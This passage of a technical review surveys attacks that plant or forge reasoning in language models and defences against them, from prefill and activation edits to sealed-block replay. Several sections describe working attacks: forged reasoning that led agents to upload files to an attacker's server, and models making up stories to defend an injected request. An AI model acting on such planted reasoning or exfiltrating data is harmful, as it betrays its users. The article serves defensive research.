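| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

*The researchers' preferred statistical model puts the effect of style on Claude Opus 4.5's resistance close to 1. The effect of stance on Claude Haiku 4.5's detection could be due to chance.*

For the Claude models, detecting altered reasoning depended mainly on whether it sounded like them, and resisting it depended mainly on whether they agreed with it. A model can resist altered reasoning without judging who wrote it, because the question is still in its context and it can work out its preference again and move back towards it. For Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, a foreign style made no difference to detection.

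Style-based detection mostly fails when the planted text imitates the target model's style. When the researchers gave the writer of the planted text five samples of the target's genuine output to imitate, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning and from 35% to zero for direct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for planted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. CoT Forgery starts from the same kind of samples, so an attacker using it could evade such detection too.

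Resistance fell less than detection under imitation, and it may be the more useful defence where a model has firm commitments. On 331 questions about ethics and the model's own conduct, such as whether it would endorse seeking power, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted planted reasoning 86.8% of the time, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell to 52.7%, barely above chance. A model can therefore reject a planted conclusion while still treating the planted text as its own. Even when Claude objected openly, it almost never disowned the text, and instead called the question loaded or apologised for having overthought its earlier answer.

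### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

Some of the apparent self-recognition was an artifact of the test. Outsiders can't write into a closed model's native reasoning, so Wang and colleagues turned it off and put the planted reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marked it as thinking. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged planted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time. It nearly always meant the tag, which it rarely writes when answering a casual question.

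The tag is probably not the whole explanation, because in the paper's printed examples the model's untampered replies in this condition contain the same tag, and the model accepted its untampered text. A model's stated reason may also differ from what drove its answer. Still, the 95% figure comes from a model inspecting an unusual-looking reply, so it doesn't measure how well the model would notice a change in its hidden reasoning.

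On longer tasks, other clues misled the models. The researchers had six models fix software bugs, then showed each model transcripts of its own and other models' work and asked whether it had produced them. Some models were more likely to claim the successful transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and said that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and denied producing nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

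The testing software had also added tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The usual transcript viewer didn't show these tags, but they were in the models' input. Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on ordinary chats by 24 percentage points.

With so many clues of this kind, results varied widely between settings. For one wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the bug fixes and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason first, which had helped a lot with the trivial preferences, reduced its accuracy on the bug fixes to 52%.

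Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI agent was already doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages 88% of the time, the highest rate in a realistic setting. But the researchers couldn't obtain comparable transcripts in which the model really had misbehaved, so nobody knows how often it would also disown its own misdeeds.

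### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Napa and colleagues describe their results as strong evidence against this kind of self-awareness, while Wang and colleagues report that frontier models have a substantial amount of it. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. The open-weight models that Napa and colleagues tested detected almost nothing, and the four open models in Wang and colleagues' study also had weak results. The positive results come mainly from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders can't prefill the reasoning of closed models.

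The edits also differed. Two models can solve a mathematics problem in equally sensible ways, so a replaced trace may contain nothing that looks wrong. Planted text that argues for blockbuster games is easier to question when the model reliably prefers indie games and its own text states that preference a few lines later. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction of this kind in half of the past-round cases where it explained its suspicion.

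Both studies told the models that tampering was possible, but Wang and colleagues tried several ways of asking about it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between about a third and nearly all of the planted reasoning, depending on the question. Napa and colleagues used one set of instructions for each condition, so their models might have detected more with a better prompt. They also point out that further training might improve detection.

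Neither study measured whether a leading closed model notices a change to its native reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* provides the closest evidence, showing that GPT 5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 acted on malicious reasoning planted in their encrypted blocks. The two models may still have noticed the planted reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.5 often flagged planted text and followed it anyway.

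### Comparing a word with the one the model expected

A model that uses style or coherence to judge whether its own turn has been altered is reading that turn as any other reader would. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence that models also use their own earlier predictions, which an outside reader lacks.

In the experiment, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

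A model could reach that answer in two ways. It could process the sentence again and calculate that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Or it could compare "bread" with the prediction of its reply already contained in the activations from just before it, and detect that they don't match.

To tell these apart, Lindsey changed the model's activations and left the text alone. Lindsey first recorded the activations as the model was about to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations at positions before the planted word and asked the same question. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for having thought of it.

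Adding the pattern after the planted word, while the model was processing the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so it wasn't simply misreading it. The result suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it meant to say the word. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the others showed it more weakly.

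This is causal evidence, because the researcher changed the internal signal and kept the words the same. The role probes lack such evidence for forged reasoning. The model doesn't need to remember writing anything, because the activations before the planted word contain the same prediction whether or not the model then writes the next word itself.

For the same reason, the signal reflects how likely the model was to write a passage, not whether it did. A forgery that matches what the model would probably have written therefore goes unnoticed. Models also choose words partly at random, so an unlikely word is sometimes their own. Lindsey tested one out-of-place word at a time with very few prompts, and describes the ability as highly unreliable. A page of plausible forged reasoning would be much harder to detect.

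Models rarely report tampering, even when there is a clear mismatch. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", Cetoli's software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Cetoli then measured surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it.

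Average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% noted that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been replaced. Replies that commented on the word attributed it to a typo, the model's own playfulness or a mistake by the user.

The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected interference. Nonsense makes the text after it harder to predict no matter who wrote it, so the rise shows only that the models responded to an odd context. The models were also fairly small, and Cetoli changed their answers, not their reasoning. However, Cetoli didn't ask the models whether they had noticed anything, so the result avoids the bias caused by models' tendency to answer yes to yes-or-no questions about tampering.

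### Defending a request that nobody made

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, edited a model's activations so that it mistook what the user had asked for. The study used six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the user asks for a haiku about a cellphone and the edit makes the model write about a quark:

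1. Ask the model for a haiku about a quark, and record its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to write.
2. Remove the part of those activations that isn't specific to the topic.
3. Give the model the real request, for a haiku about a cellphone, and add what remains to its activations at the end of that prompt, across a range of layers.
4. Let the model write without further interference.

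The third step replaces each activation vector h with h + v, where v is the part specific to quarks. The word "quark" never appears in the prompt.

When Ou told the models to quote the request they had received word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. The four models whose finished poems Ou could score wrote 99% of their haiku about the injected topic. Their reasoning traces were about that topic from the start and showed no sign of conflict, so someone who read only the trace would have seen nothing wrong.

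Ou then added warnings to the prompt.

| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Reread the request and check the subject | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| A statement of the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% |

*The remaining haiku were about neither topic, or the model didn't write one.*

The smallest of these models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made up a story about the user in 29% of the reasoning traces it wrote after a warning. In one trace, it claimed that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. In the other 71%, it just asserted the injected topic. The model used such stories to explain away the contradiction more often when the prompt contradicted the injected belief more directly, from 8% of traces after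 the vaguest warning to 46% after the one that named the true topic.

When asked to check itself, the model never recovered the true topic in 24 attempts. Ou argues that a self-check compares the answer with the model's internal sense of the request, which the edit has changed. In a few further tests, a later message stating the real request corrected the output, but the model's reasoning described the message as the user changing their mind and kept the false history.

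These results seem to conflict with another of Lindsey's experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about 20% of the concepts injected into its activations. Ou suggests that an injected concept can stand out against an intact request, whereas Ou's edit changed the model's representation of the request itself, leaving no intact version to compare it with. The models also differ, and nobody has tried Ou's edit on a large closed model. Ou's results do agree with Lindsey's planted-word experiment, in which Claude accepted the word and invented a reason for it when Lindsey altered the activations before the word.

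Ou also considers the possibility that the edit corrupts what the model perceives, and that the model then reports this perception honestly. As evidence against this, the models also misquoted a warning placed outside the edited part of the prompt. The same warning corrected the false request when Ou put that request in ordinary text, so the edit had more effect than a misleading sentence would have had.

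The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so an attacker can't make it by posting text on a web page or altering a saved reasoning trace. Someone with the same access could look for it, and Ou found that a layer-by-layer scan of the activations reveals the injected topic. The saved conversation contains no trace of the edit, and the model's account of what the user asked for is wrong.

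## Can a model be trained to authenticate its own reasoning?

Authenticating a passage means establishing who wrote it from a sign that only its true author can produce. Checking whether the passage is correct doesn't reveal its author. In the library example, the model concluded that the late hours apply because today is Thursday. That step would match the date and the web page even if an outsider had written it. Models also write false steps of their own, so an error doesn't show that an outsider wrote the passage.

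Models that haven't been trained to detect edits to their reasoning rarely notice them, though Napa and colleagues suggest that further training might help. The benefit would depend on which sign of editing the model learns to use.

### How much style can prove

Bayes' rule gives the amount that a text can reveal about its author:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(text | own) / P(text | forged)

The prior odds are the odds that the model wrote the passage, judged before reading it. P(text | own) is the probability that the model would write exactly this text, and P(text | forged) is the probability that a forger would. Suppose nine in ten passages of this kind are genuine, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. If the model is 20 times as likely as a clumsy forger to write this text, the odds rise to 180 to 1.

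Now suppose the forger downloads the same open-weight model, gives it the same conversation and copies its output. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The text carries no evidence about its author, however well the model knows its own style. This result follows from probability theory, not from an experiment, and it holds for any reader who has only the text.

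A real forger wants a particular conclusion, which changes the odds. Suppose the model would declare a harmful request permissible once in a hundred attempts, and the forger reruns it until it does. The forger is then a hundred times as likely as the model to produce a passage with that conclusion, so odds of 9 to 1 that the model wrote the passage become about 11 to 1 that the forger supplied it. But all of this evidence comes from the unusual conclusion. The ratio is the same for every passage that reaches it, including the ones the model writes unprompted, and studying the style adds nothing.

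Models do compute something close to the numerator of the ratio. Adding up the surprisal of each token in a passage gives −ln P(text | own). In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models react to this quantity. They had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no chat training, showed no such difference.

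The same researchers followed one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its training. After the first stage, when it learned from example conversations, its own text lowered its entropy only in the assistant's turn. After the next stage, when it was trained to prefer better answers, its own text also lowered its entropy in the user's turn. This change is bad for security because the model now reacted to familiar text regardless of the role marker. However, low entropy isn't the same as trust, and the experiment used answers, not reasoning traces.

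Developers can train this kind of recognition directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which fine-tuning made models very good at telling their own outputs from text by other models and people. Such training helps a model estimate the ratio accurately, but it can't move the ratio away from 1 when the forger uses the same model.

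### The marker already carries the answer

A reserved role marker is better evidence than style that reasoning is the model's own. If the tokenizer keeps outsiders from writing the marker's token id, forged reasoning on a web page can't have a genuine marker in front of it, so the model could detect the forgery by checking that one token. That would defeat CoT Forgery, but not prefill or edits to stored reasoning.

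The two-layer circuit that Edelman and colleagues describe would read the marker like this:

1. In the first layer, each token looks at the token just before it and records whether that was a genuine message opening.
2. In the second layer, the model looks back for the latest role name that carries such a record, and takes that as the role.

The circuit needs only 12 numbers per token, a tiny fraction of what a real model has. It distinguishes users from tools, but a reasoning marker would need the same kind of lookup.

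Their proof that the circuit finds the true role also allows a model to mix the marker with clues from the content, within limits. Let *w* be the weight on the marker, and let *M* be the largest content score of any token, where the score is the logarithm of how much more common a token is in one role than in the other. The model is certain to get the role right if

w > 2M / (1 + 2M)

If the most telling word is 20 times as common in user messages as in tool results, *M* is about 3, and the marker needs more than 86% of the weight. A model that relies mostly on markers could still mistake a passage with enough user-like words for a user message.

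### What training finds instead

Training doesn't seem to lead models to this circuit. The small transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained relied first on content and later on anything that looked like a marker. The models had to use one set of words to answer users and another to answer tools, so each reply showed which role the model had inferred. In the last 400 of 1,100 training steps, half the conversations contained a message filled with the other role's words, and the model had to reply according to the message's true role.

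| Attack on the toy model | After training on conversations | After training against misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| The other role's words, no false marker | Fooled | Mostly correct |
| Imitation marker, true role's words | Mostly correct | Fooled |
| Imitation marker and the other role's words | Fooled | Fooled slightly less often |

At first, the model attended to the words just before its reply. After the last stage of training, it attended to the latest role name that seemed to open a message, whether the opening was genuine or typed. Typed labels had been a useful guide in pretraining, where a tenth of the text used labels made of ordinary tokens, and nothing in the later stages penalised the model for relying on them. The same pattern appeared in three-layer models.

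The version of Qwen3.5-27B trained against fake markers supports the same conclusion. After training on four styles of imitation, it also rejected a style it hadn't been trained on, imitations of Qwen's own markers, but misleading content still fooled it every time. A model that had learned to look up the last genuine marker would have passed both tests, so this version must have learned something narrower, such as how to spot a fake marker.

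The researchers didn't take the obvious next step of training a version on both kinds of deception at once. They accept that adding such examples to the training data may eventually solve role spoofing, but they consider it brittle to keep adding special cases. Their experiments also covered only users and tools. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment that places forged reasoning, written in the model's own style, behind the wrong marker.

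### Secret tags

If a model doesn't learn to rely on its reserved markers, a developer can give it tags that change with every request. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses five, each computed from changing information and a secret key. One surrounds the user's instruction in the prompt, and another surrounds the outside text. The model has to put its reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to any other instruction inside the remaining three, each in its own tag. A program then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest.

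An attacker who knows the whole scheme still can't predict the tags. The method cut attack success to nearly zero on GPT-3.5. In InjecAgent's simulated tool use, it cut attack success to zero on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The program is partly responsible for these results, because the model may answer the attacker's instruction as long as it puts the response under the right tag. Both models are old, and the attacks were ordinary injections and fake replies, not forged reasoning.

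*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding six random characters to the field names in tool results and telling the model to trust only fields that include them. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible tags, so even a tag this short is hard to guess.

An attacker is more likely to steal a tag than to guess it. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) describes separators computed from a session identifier, the time and a random number. Anyone who finds those three values in a log can recreate the separator, so the paper recommends adding a secret key when outsiders can read the source code. The model can also reveal a tag, since it has to read the tag to use it. One of the paper's test attacks tells the model to repeat its boundary strings.

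Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, goes further and attaches a digital signature and a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", to each part of the prompt. A gateway checks the signatures and rejects a prompt with a forged one. In 300 tests on models from two providers, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time without the fences and never with them. But the model itself can't check a signature. It follows written instructions about what the labels mean, so an attacker might still get it to ignore them. Peh expects better results from models trained to respect the fences.

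None of these tags would prove that the model wrote the reasoning inside them, because someone who can edit a stored reasoning trace can change the text and leave the tags in place.

### Training models to disown planted answers

Developers could also train a model to report tampering. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested this on visible answers. They began open-weight models' answers to harmful requests with words of agreement and let the models continue. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" For comparison, they asked the same question about answers the models had written unaided.

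They tested ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When the planted opening changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended. The researchers call the difference between the share of unaided answers a model claims and the share of planted ones the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | unaided) − P(claim | planted)

The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, on Qwen3-14B, which still claimed 12.7% of the planted answers.

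The models seem to disown these answers mainly because the content is harmful. Llama models' explanations usually cited a breach of their guidelines, and Gemma models' explanations cited a failure of their safety protocols. When the researchers removed a direction that drives refusals from the activations of six models, the recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero on all six. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap on several models, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. When the planted opening was harmless, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B no longer distinguished the two kinds of answer. The two larger Gemma models still did, but these openings were unrelated to the request, which may have helped the models detect them.

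Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to say that their unaided answers were their own and that the planted ones were not. They tried three methods: copying correct replies, learning from a reward, and learning from pairs of good and bad replies. The table shows the results of training on pairs for the six larger models, tested on requests from a benchmark not used in training.

| Model | Recognition gap, "Did you mean to say that?" | Recognition gap, "Did anyone tamper?" | Attack success with a planted opening |
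|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7 → 67.0 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 62.5% → 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 61.3% → 67.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 → 46.2 | 21.2 → 14.1 | 65.2% → 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 → 66.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 63.0% → 66.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6 → 27.6 | −11.8 → −14.0 | 46.1% → 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 → 6.0 | 0.2 → −0.2 | 67.0% → 68.0% |

*Each cell gives the figure before and after training. Gaps are in percentage points. The attack success rates come from the larger of two judge models.*

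The models improved on the question they had practised but not on the one about tampering. Much of the improvement came from claiming more of their own answers. Qwen3-8B went from claiming 59% of its unaided answers to claiming 93%, while the share of planted answers it claimed rose from 30% to 36%.

The training also made the models easier to attack. With the larger judge, attack success rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and method. With the smaller judge, it fell on Llama-3.1-8B under all three methods but rose by as much as 28.6 points on Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the increases occur because the same weights produce both the original continuation and the later self-report, so adjusting them while the model reads a harmful answer also changes how it continues such answers.

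These results don't rule out training a model to authenticate its own text, because the training never required that skill. The planted answers were often harmful and the model's unaided answers mostly weren't, so a model could earn most of its reward by judging the content. A stricter test would plant harmless text in the model's own style. Even with perfect training, Bayes' rule would still limit how well the model could detect text from a forger using the same model.

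### Training models to recover from bad reasoning

A model can resist planted reasoning without knowing who wrote it if it notices that the reasoning is flawed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, showed that models rarely do this by default. When they made four models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests, the average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%.

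RECAP trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning. For half of the safety training prompts, another model writes the opening of the reasoning, which leans towards complying if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to depart from the opening to earn it. Training adjusts the model only for the words it writes after the opening, so it isn't trained to produce the flawed reasoning itself.

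The researchers compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table gives the share of safe answers to StrongREJECT requests for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Planted reasoning | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The opening | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
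| The entire trace | 70.3% | 98.1% | 73.5% | 96.5% |

In the last row, the model had no chance to correct its reasoning and had to reject the conclusion when it wrote the answer. RECAP also worked when an attacker restarted the reasoning and planted the same opening again. After three rounds, 97.4% of answers were safe with RECAP, compared with 69.7% with ordinary training.

When every safety prompt had a planted opening, the model became less safe than with an intermediate share, because it hadn't learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. Planting good reasoning was worse than planting none, since the model could earn its reward by following that reasoning.

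*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar result from a different method, which trains a model to process an attacked prompt much as it processes the clean version. The trained model stayed robust when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a compliant trace that the same model had written before the training. Such a trace probably sounds much like the model's own reasoning, so this test comes close to the case in which style gives no evidence of forgery.

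### The cost of distrust

Ye and colleagues object that a model that distrusts anything resembling reasoning must also distrust its own reasoning, and they see the same problem in other roles. An agent that treats every upload request as a likely attack will also resist its real user, leaving the model rather than the user to decide what to allow.

Even an accurate filter for forged reasoning can reject more genuine steps than forged ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reasoning steps for every forged one it reads, and the filter catches 99% of forgeries but wrongly rejects 1% of genuine steps. The agent would throw away about ten of its own steps for each forgery it caught. Attackers can also reword their text until it passes. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested a defence called SENTINEL, which stopped every basic forgery in an agent's memory but did almost nothing against reworded ones.

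The case for checking conclusions is stronger because checking does little harm to genuine reasoning. When the model rechecks a correct step, it reaches the same conclusion and takes only some extra time. Rechecking a wrong step helps regardless of who wrote it.

The Qwen-14B model trained with RECAP used about as many tokens in total as its ordinary counterpart, with slightly longer reasoning on safety questions and shorter reasoning in mathematics. Mathematics scores didn't fall. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's helpfulness score was 90.4% before either kind of training, 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 91.9% after RECAP. These are small models on short tasks, and an agent that rechecked every step of a day's work would use more tokens.

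Ye and colleagues' concern about oversight depends on how a model departs from bad reasoning. RECAP's models often revise it in writing, so someone reading the trace can see both the planted conclusion and its rejection. The trace would be misleading if a model ignored the reasoning there without saying so. The last row of the RECAP table comes close to this, since the model refuses in its answer after reasoning in favor of complying.

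A model that could authenticate its own reasoning would also make prefill less useful in safety tests. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure prefill awareness and account for it.

Checking also works only when the model can see the evidence. A harmful request is still visible after someone plants reasoning that excuses it, and the library's hours are still on the page. A forged note that the user has approved a payment is harder to check, because the model has to find the user's message giving approval and be able to tell the user's words from an imitation.

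## What can the serving system verify on the model's behalf?

A model may misread who sent a message, but the server that assembles the conversation has a record of each message's true role. Edelman and colleagues point out that role confusion can therefore be checked against a correct answer, unlike many subtler failures of language models.

The server can refuse reasoning unless it can confirm that the model wrote it. It can also inspect the model's activations for signs that the model has assigned text to the wrong role. However, it can verify only how text arrived, not who composed it.

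### Why reasoning travels through the client

An agent that calls a tool has to wait for the result, and it needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. The provider could store that reasoning, but many applications keep the conversation themselves, and some customers choose modes where the provider retains no data. In those cases, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the application has to keep the reasoning and send it back with the rest of the conversation.

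Providers don't want customers to read the raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train models on it. They also don't want anyone to edit it, because altered reasoning could steer the model. They therefore protect it with authenticated encryption before sending it out. The server encrypts the reasoning with a secret key and adds a tag, a short code computed from the key and the encrypted text. The customer can store and return the encrypted block but can't read it. If anyone changes even one character, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

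Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and puts it in a field called a signature. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the server uses this field to verify that Claude generated the reasoning, and decrypts it to rebuild the original text. Any readable text beside it is only a summary written by a different model. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject a prefilled final turn, so a developer can't write the start of Claude's next reply. Ordinary assistant text from earlier in the conversation has no such protection, and Anthropic lets developers include turns that another company's model wrote.

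Google attaches encrypted thought signatures to parts of Gemini's replies. Google's *Thought signatures* says that the server checks tool calls in the current turn of a Gemini 3 conversation and returns an error if a required signature is missing. It doesn't check earlier turns or require signatures on ordinary text. Developers sometimes need to include tool calls that Gemini didn't make, for example when they move a conversation from another model. Google strongly discourages this but documents two dummy values that turn the check off, including "skip_thought_signature_validator".

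So if a tool call appears in Gemini's history, either Gemini made it or the developer chose to skip the check. A web page can't supply the dummy value that skips the check, because its text never reaches the signature field in a properly built application. But the check can't protect a model from the developer, or from someone who has taken over the developer's software.

OpenAI's blocks may follow Fernet, a published format for encrypted data, though Green calls this partly a guess. Green found nothing in Anthropic's field that behaved like a digital signature, which anyone could check with a public key. Only the provider can check a tag made with its secret key, so an outside investigator can't use the tag to confirm that a reasoning trace is genuine.

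### Sealed blocks in the wrong conversation

Green returned sealed blocks unchanged but in the wrong place. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks out of order, in other sessions, and in sessions on a different account. OpenAI also accepted one model's blocks in requests to another model. Green inferred that each company was probably sealing everyone's reasoning with a single key.

A server could accept a block without its contents affecting the model, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one case, though, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number. When Green moved the sealed reasoning to a new session on another account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it. Green reported the findings to OpenAI, which said it couldn't reproduce them, and to Anthropic, which said it saw no security implications in replays.

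In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that the problem was more serious. In tests in early July, the Claude models could read one another's blocks, except those from Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier OpenAI models, and the Gemini models could all read one another's. The paper also showed that outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning, including 182 passwords, keys and other credentials from publicly shared session logs.

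Sealed blocks can also carry an attacker's instructions. The attacker can't write into a block, but can get a model to reason about an instruction and then keep the block that the server seals. In one demonstration, the researchers gave o4-mini a standing instruction to back up presentation files to an outside server. They moved the resulting block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file to the attacker's server.

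The second demonstration used a long automated research session of the kind that people publish so that others can continue it. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to log its research methods and upload the log, then placed the resulting sealed block near the end of a session run by Opus 4.7. When the session continued, Opus 4.7 uploaded the log after every change.

The paper gives no success rates for these attacks, so it shows that they are possible but not how often they would work. They also require the victim to resume a conversation that the attacker has tampered with. But they are unusually hard to notice, because the encryption hides the instruction from the user and from any monitor that reads only the visible conversation.

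### What a signature proves

In both demonstrations, the signatures were valid. One of the company's models had written the reasoning, and nobody had changed it since. But the model had written it in a different conversation, and the signature didn't tie the reasoning to that conversation.

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to pay a plumber's $90 bill, and approves the payment. The model writes "The user has approved this payment", and the server seals that sentence. On Friday, a bill for $9,000 arrives that nobody has approved. Someone who can edit the stored conversation inserts Monday's sealed sentence.

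If the tag covers only the reasoning, the server computes it like this:

tag = MAC(K, R)

K is the secret key, R is the reasoning, and MAC (message authentication code) is the function that produces the tag. R is the same on Friday as it was on Monday, so the tag matches. The model then reads in its own verified reasoning that the user has approved the payment.

The server could instead include the account, the session and the earlier conversation in the calculation:

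tag = MAC(K, R ‖ account ‖ session ‖ H(history))

The symbol ‖ means joining the items together, and H is a hash, a function that reduces the history to a short fingerprint. Friday's history has a different fingerprint from Monday's, so the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

| What someone does | Tag covers the reasoning alone | Tag also covers account, session and history |
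|---|---|---|
| Changes a word of the sealed reasoning | Server rejects the block | Server rejects the block |
| Moves Monday's block into Friday's conversation | Server accepts it | Server rejects it |
| Changes $90 to $9,000 in Monday's conversation | Server accepts the block | Server rejects the block |
| Sends Monday's entire conversation again, unchanged | Server accepts the block | Server accepts the block |
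| Hides a forged approval in the bill before the agent first reads it | Server accepts the model's later reasoning | Server accepts the model's later reasoning |

To detect a replay of the whole conversation, the server would have to record what it had already received, and so would lose part of the advantage of leaving storage to the client.

The forged approval in the last row gets through because the bill is a tool result, which doesn't need a reasoning signature. If the forgery fools the model, the model writes in its own reasoning that the user has approved the payment. The server then gives this false conclusion a valid signature, because the model did write it. So neither kind of signature can stop CoT Forgery, whether the forged reasoning is in a web page or in a user's message.

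Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of technical documentation, advises developers who delete injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appeared. Otherwise the model could keep using conclusions it drew from the deleted text.

### How providers have tightened the checks

The most thorough fix would be to keep reasoning on the server and give the client only a random identifier for it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* suggests this but notes that it would require more storage and make the service considerably more complex.

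Tying a block to its full history is cheaper but can break legitimate software. Applications often summarise old messages to save space, branch a conversation in two, or switch to a cheaper model partway through. The paper therefore proposes a looser chain that ties each block to the user, the session and the block before it:

c₍ₙ₊₁₎ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here rₙ is the reasoning in block n, the salts are extra values mixed in before hashing, and c₍ₙ₊₁₎ is the fingerprint the server stores with the next block. An attacker would need a whole session instead of a single block. The server could still let an application drop old blocks, as long as the rest stayed in order. For blocks already in circulation, the paper recommends that providers retire their old keys, although this would also stop customers from resuming saved sessions.

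Green reported in May that blocks were portable but did not persuade the companies to act. After the August findings, however, they responded quickly. They all acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. In a summary of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, one of the researchers says the companies largely fixed the problem by tightening validation, for example by adding session information so that a block works only in its original conversation and with its original model.

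Anthropic's published rules are stricter than the proposed chain because, on models that run the new check, they tie a thinking block to the system prompt, the tool descriptions and every earlier message. If any of these change, the server returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the affected blocks and lets Claude answer without them. But the rules are looser than the earlier summary because some models can still read other models' blocks. For instance, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the other way round.

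In a customer notice with the same title, Anthropic explains which accounts the rules cover.

| Model | History check on accounts created from 31 August 2026 | History check on older accounts | Blocks work only in the account that made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

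*"Account" includes linked accounts, such as others in the same organisation.*

Under these rules, an older account that uses Opus 5.5 has neither protection. Blocks from older models such as Haiku 4.5 aren't tied to an account either, and every current Claude model can read them. The published attacks have stopped working, so Anthropic may have other checks that it doesn't describe.

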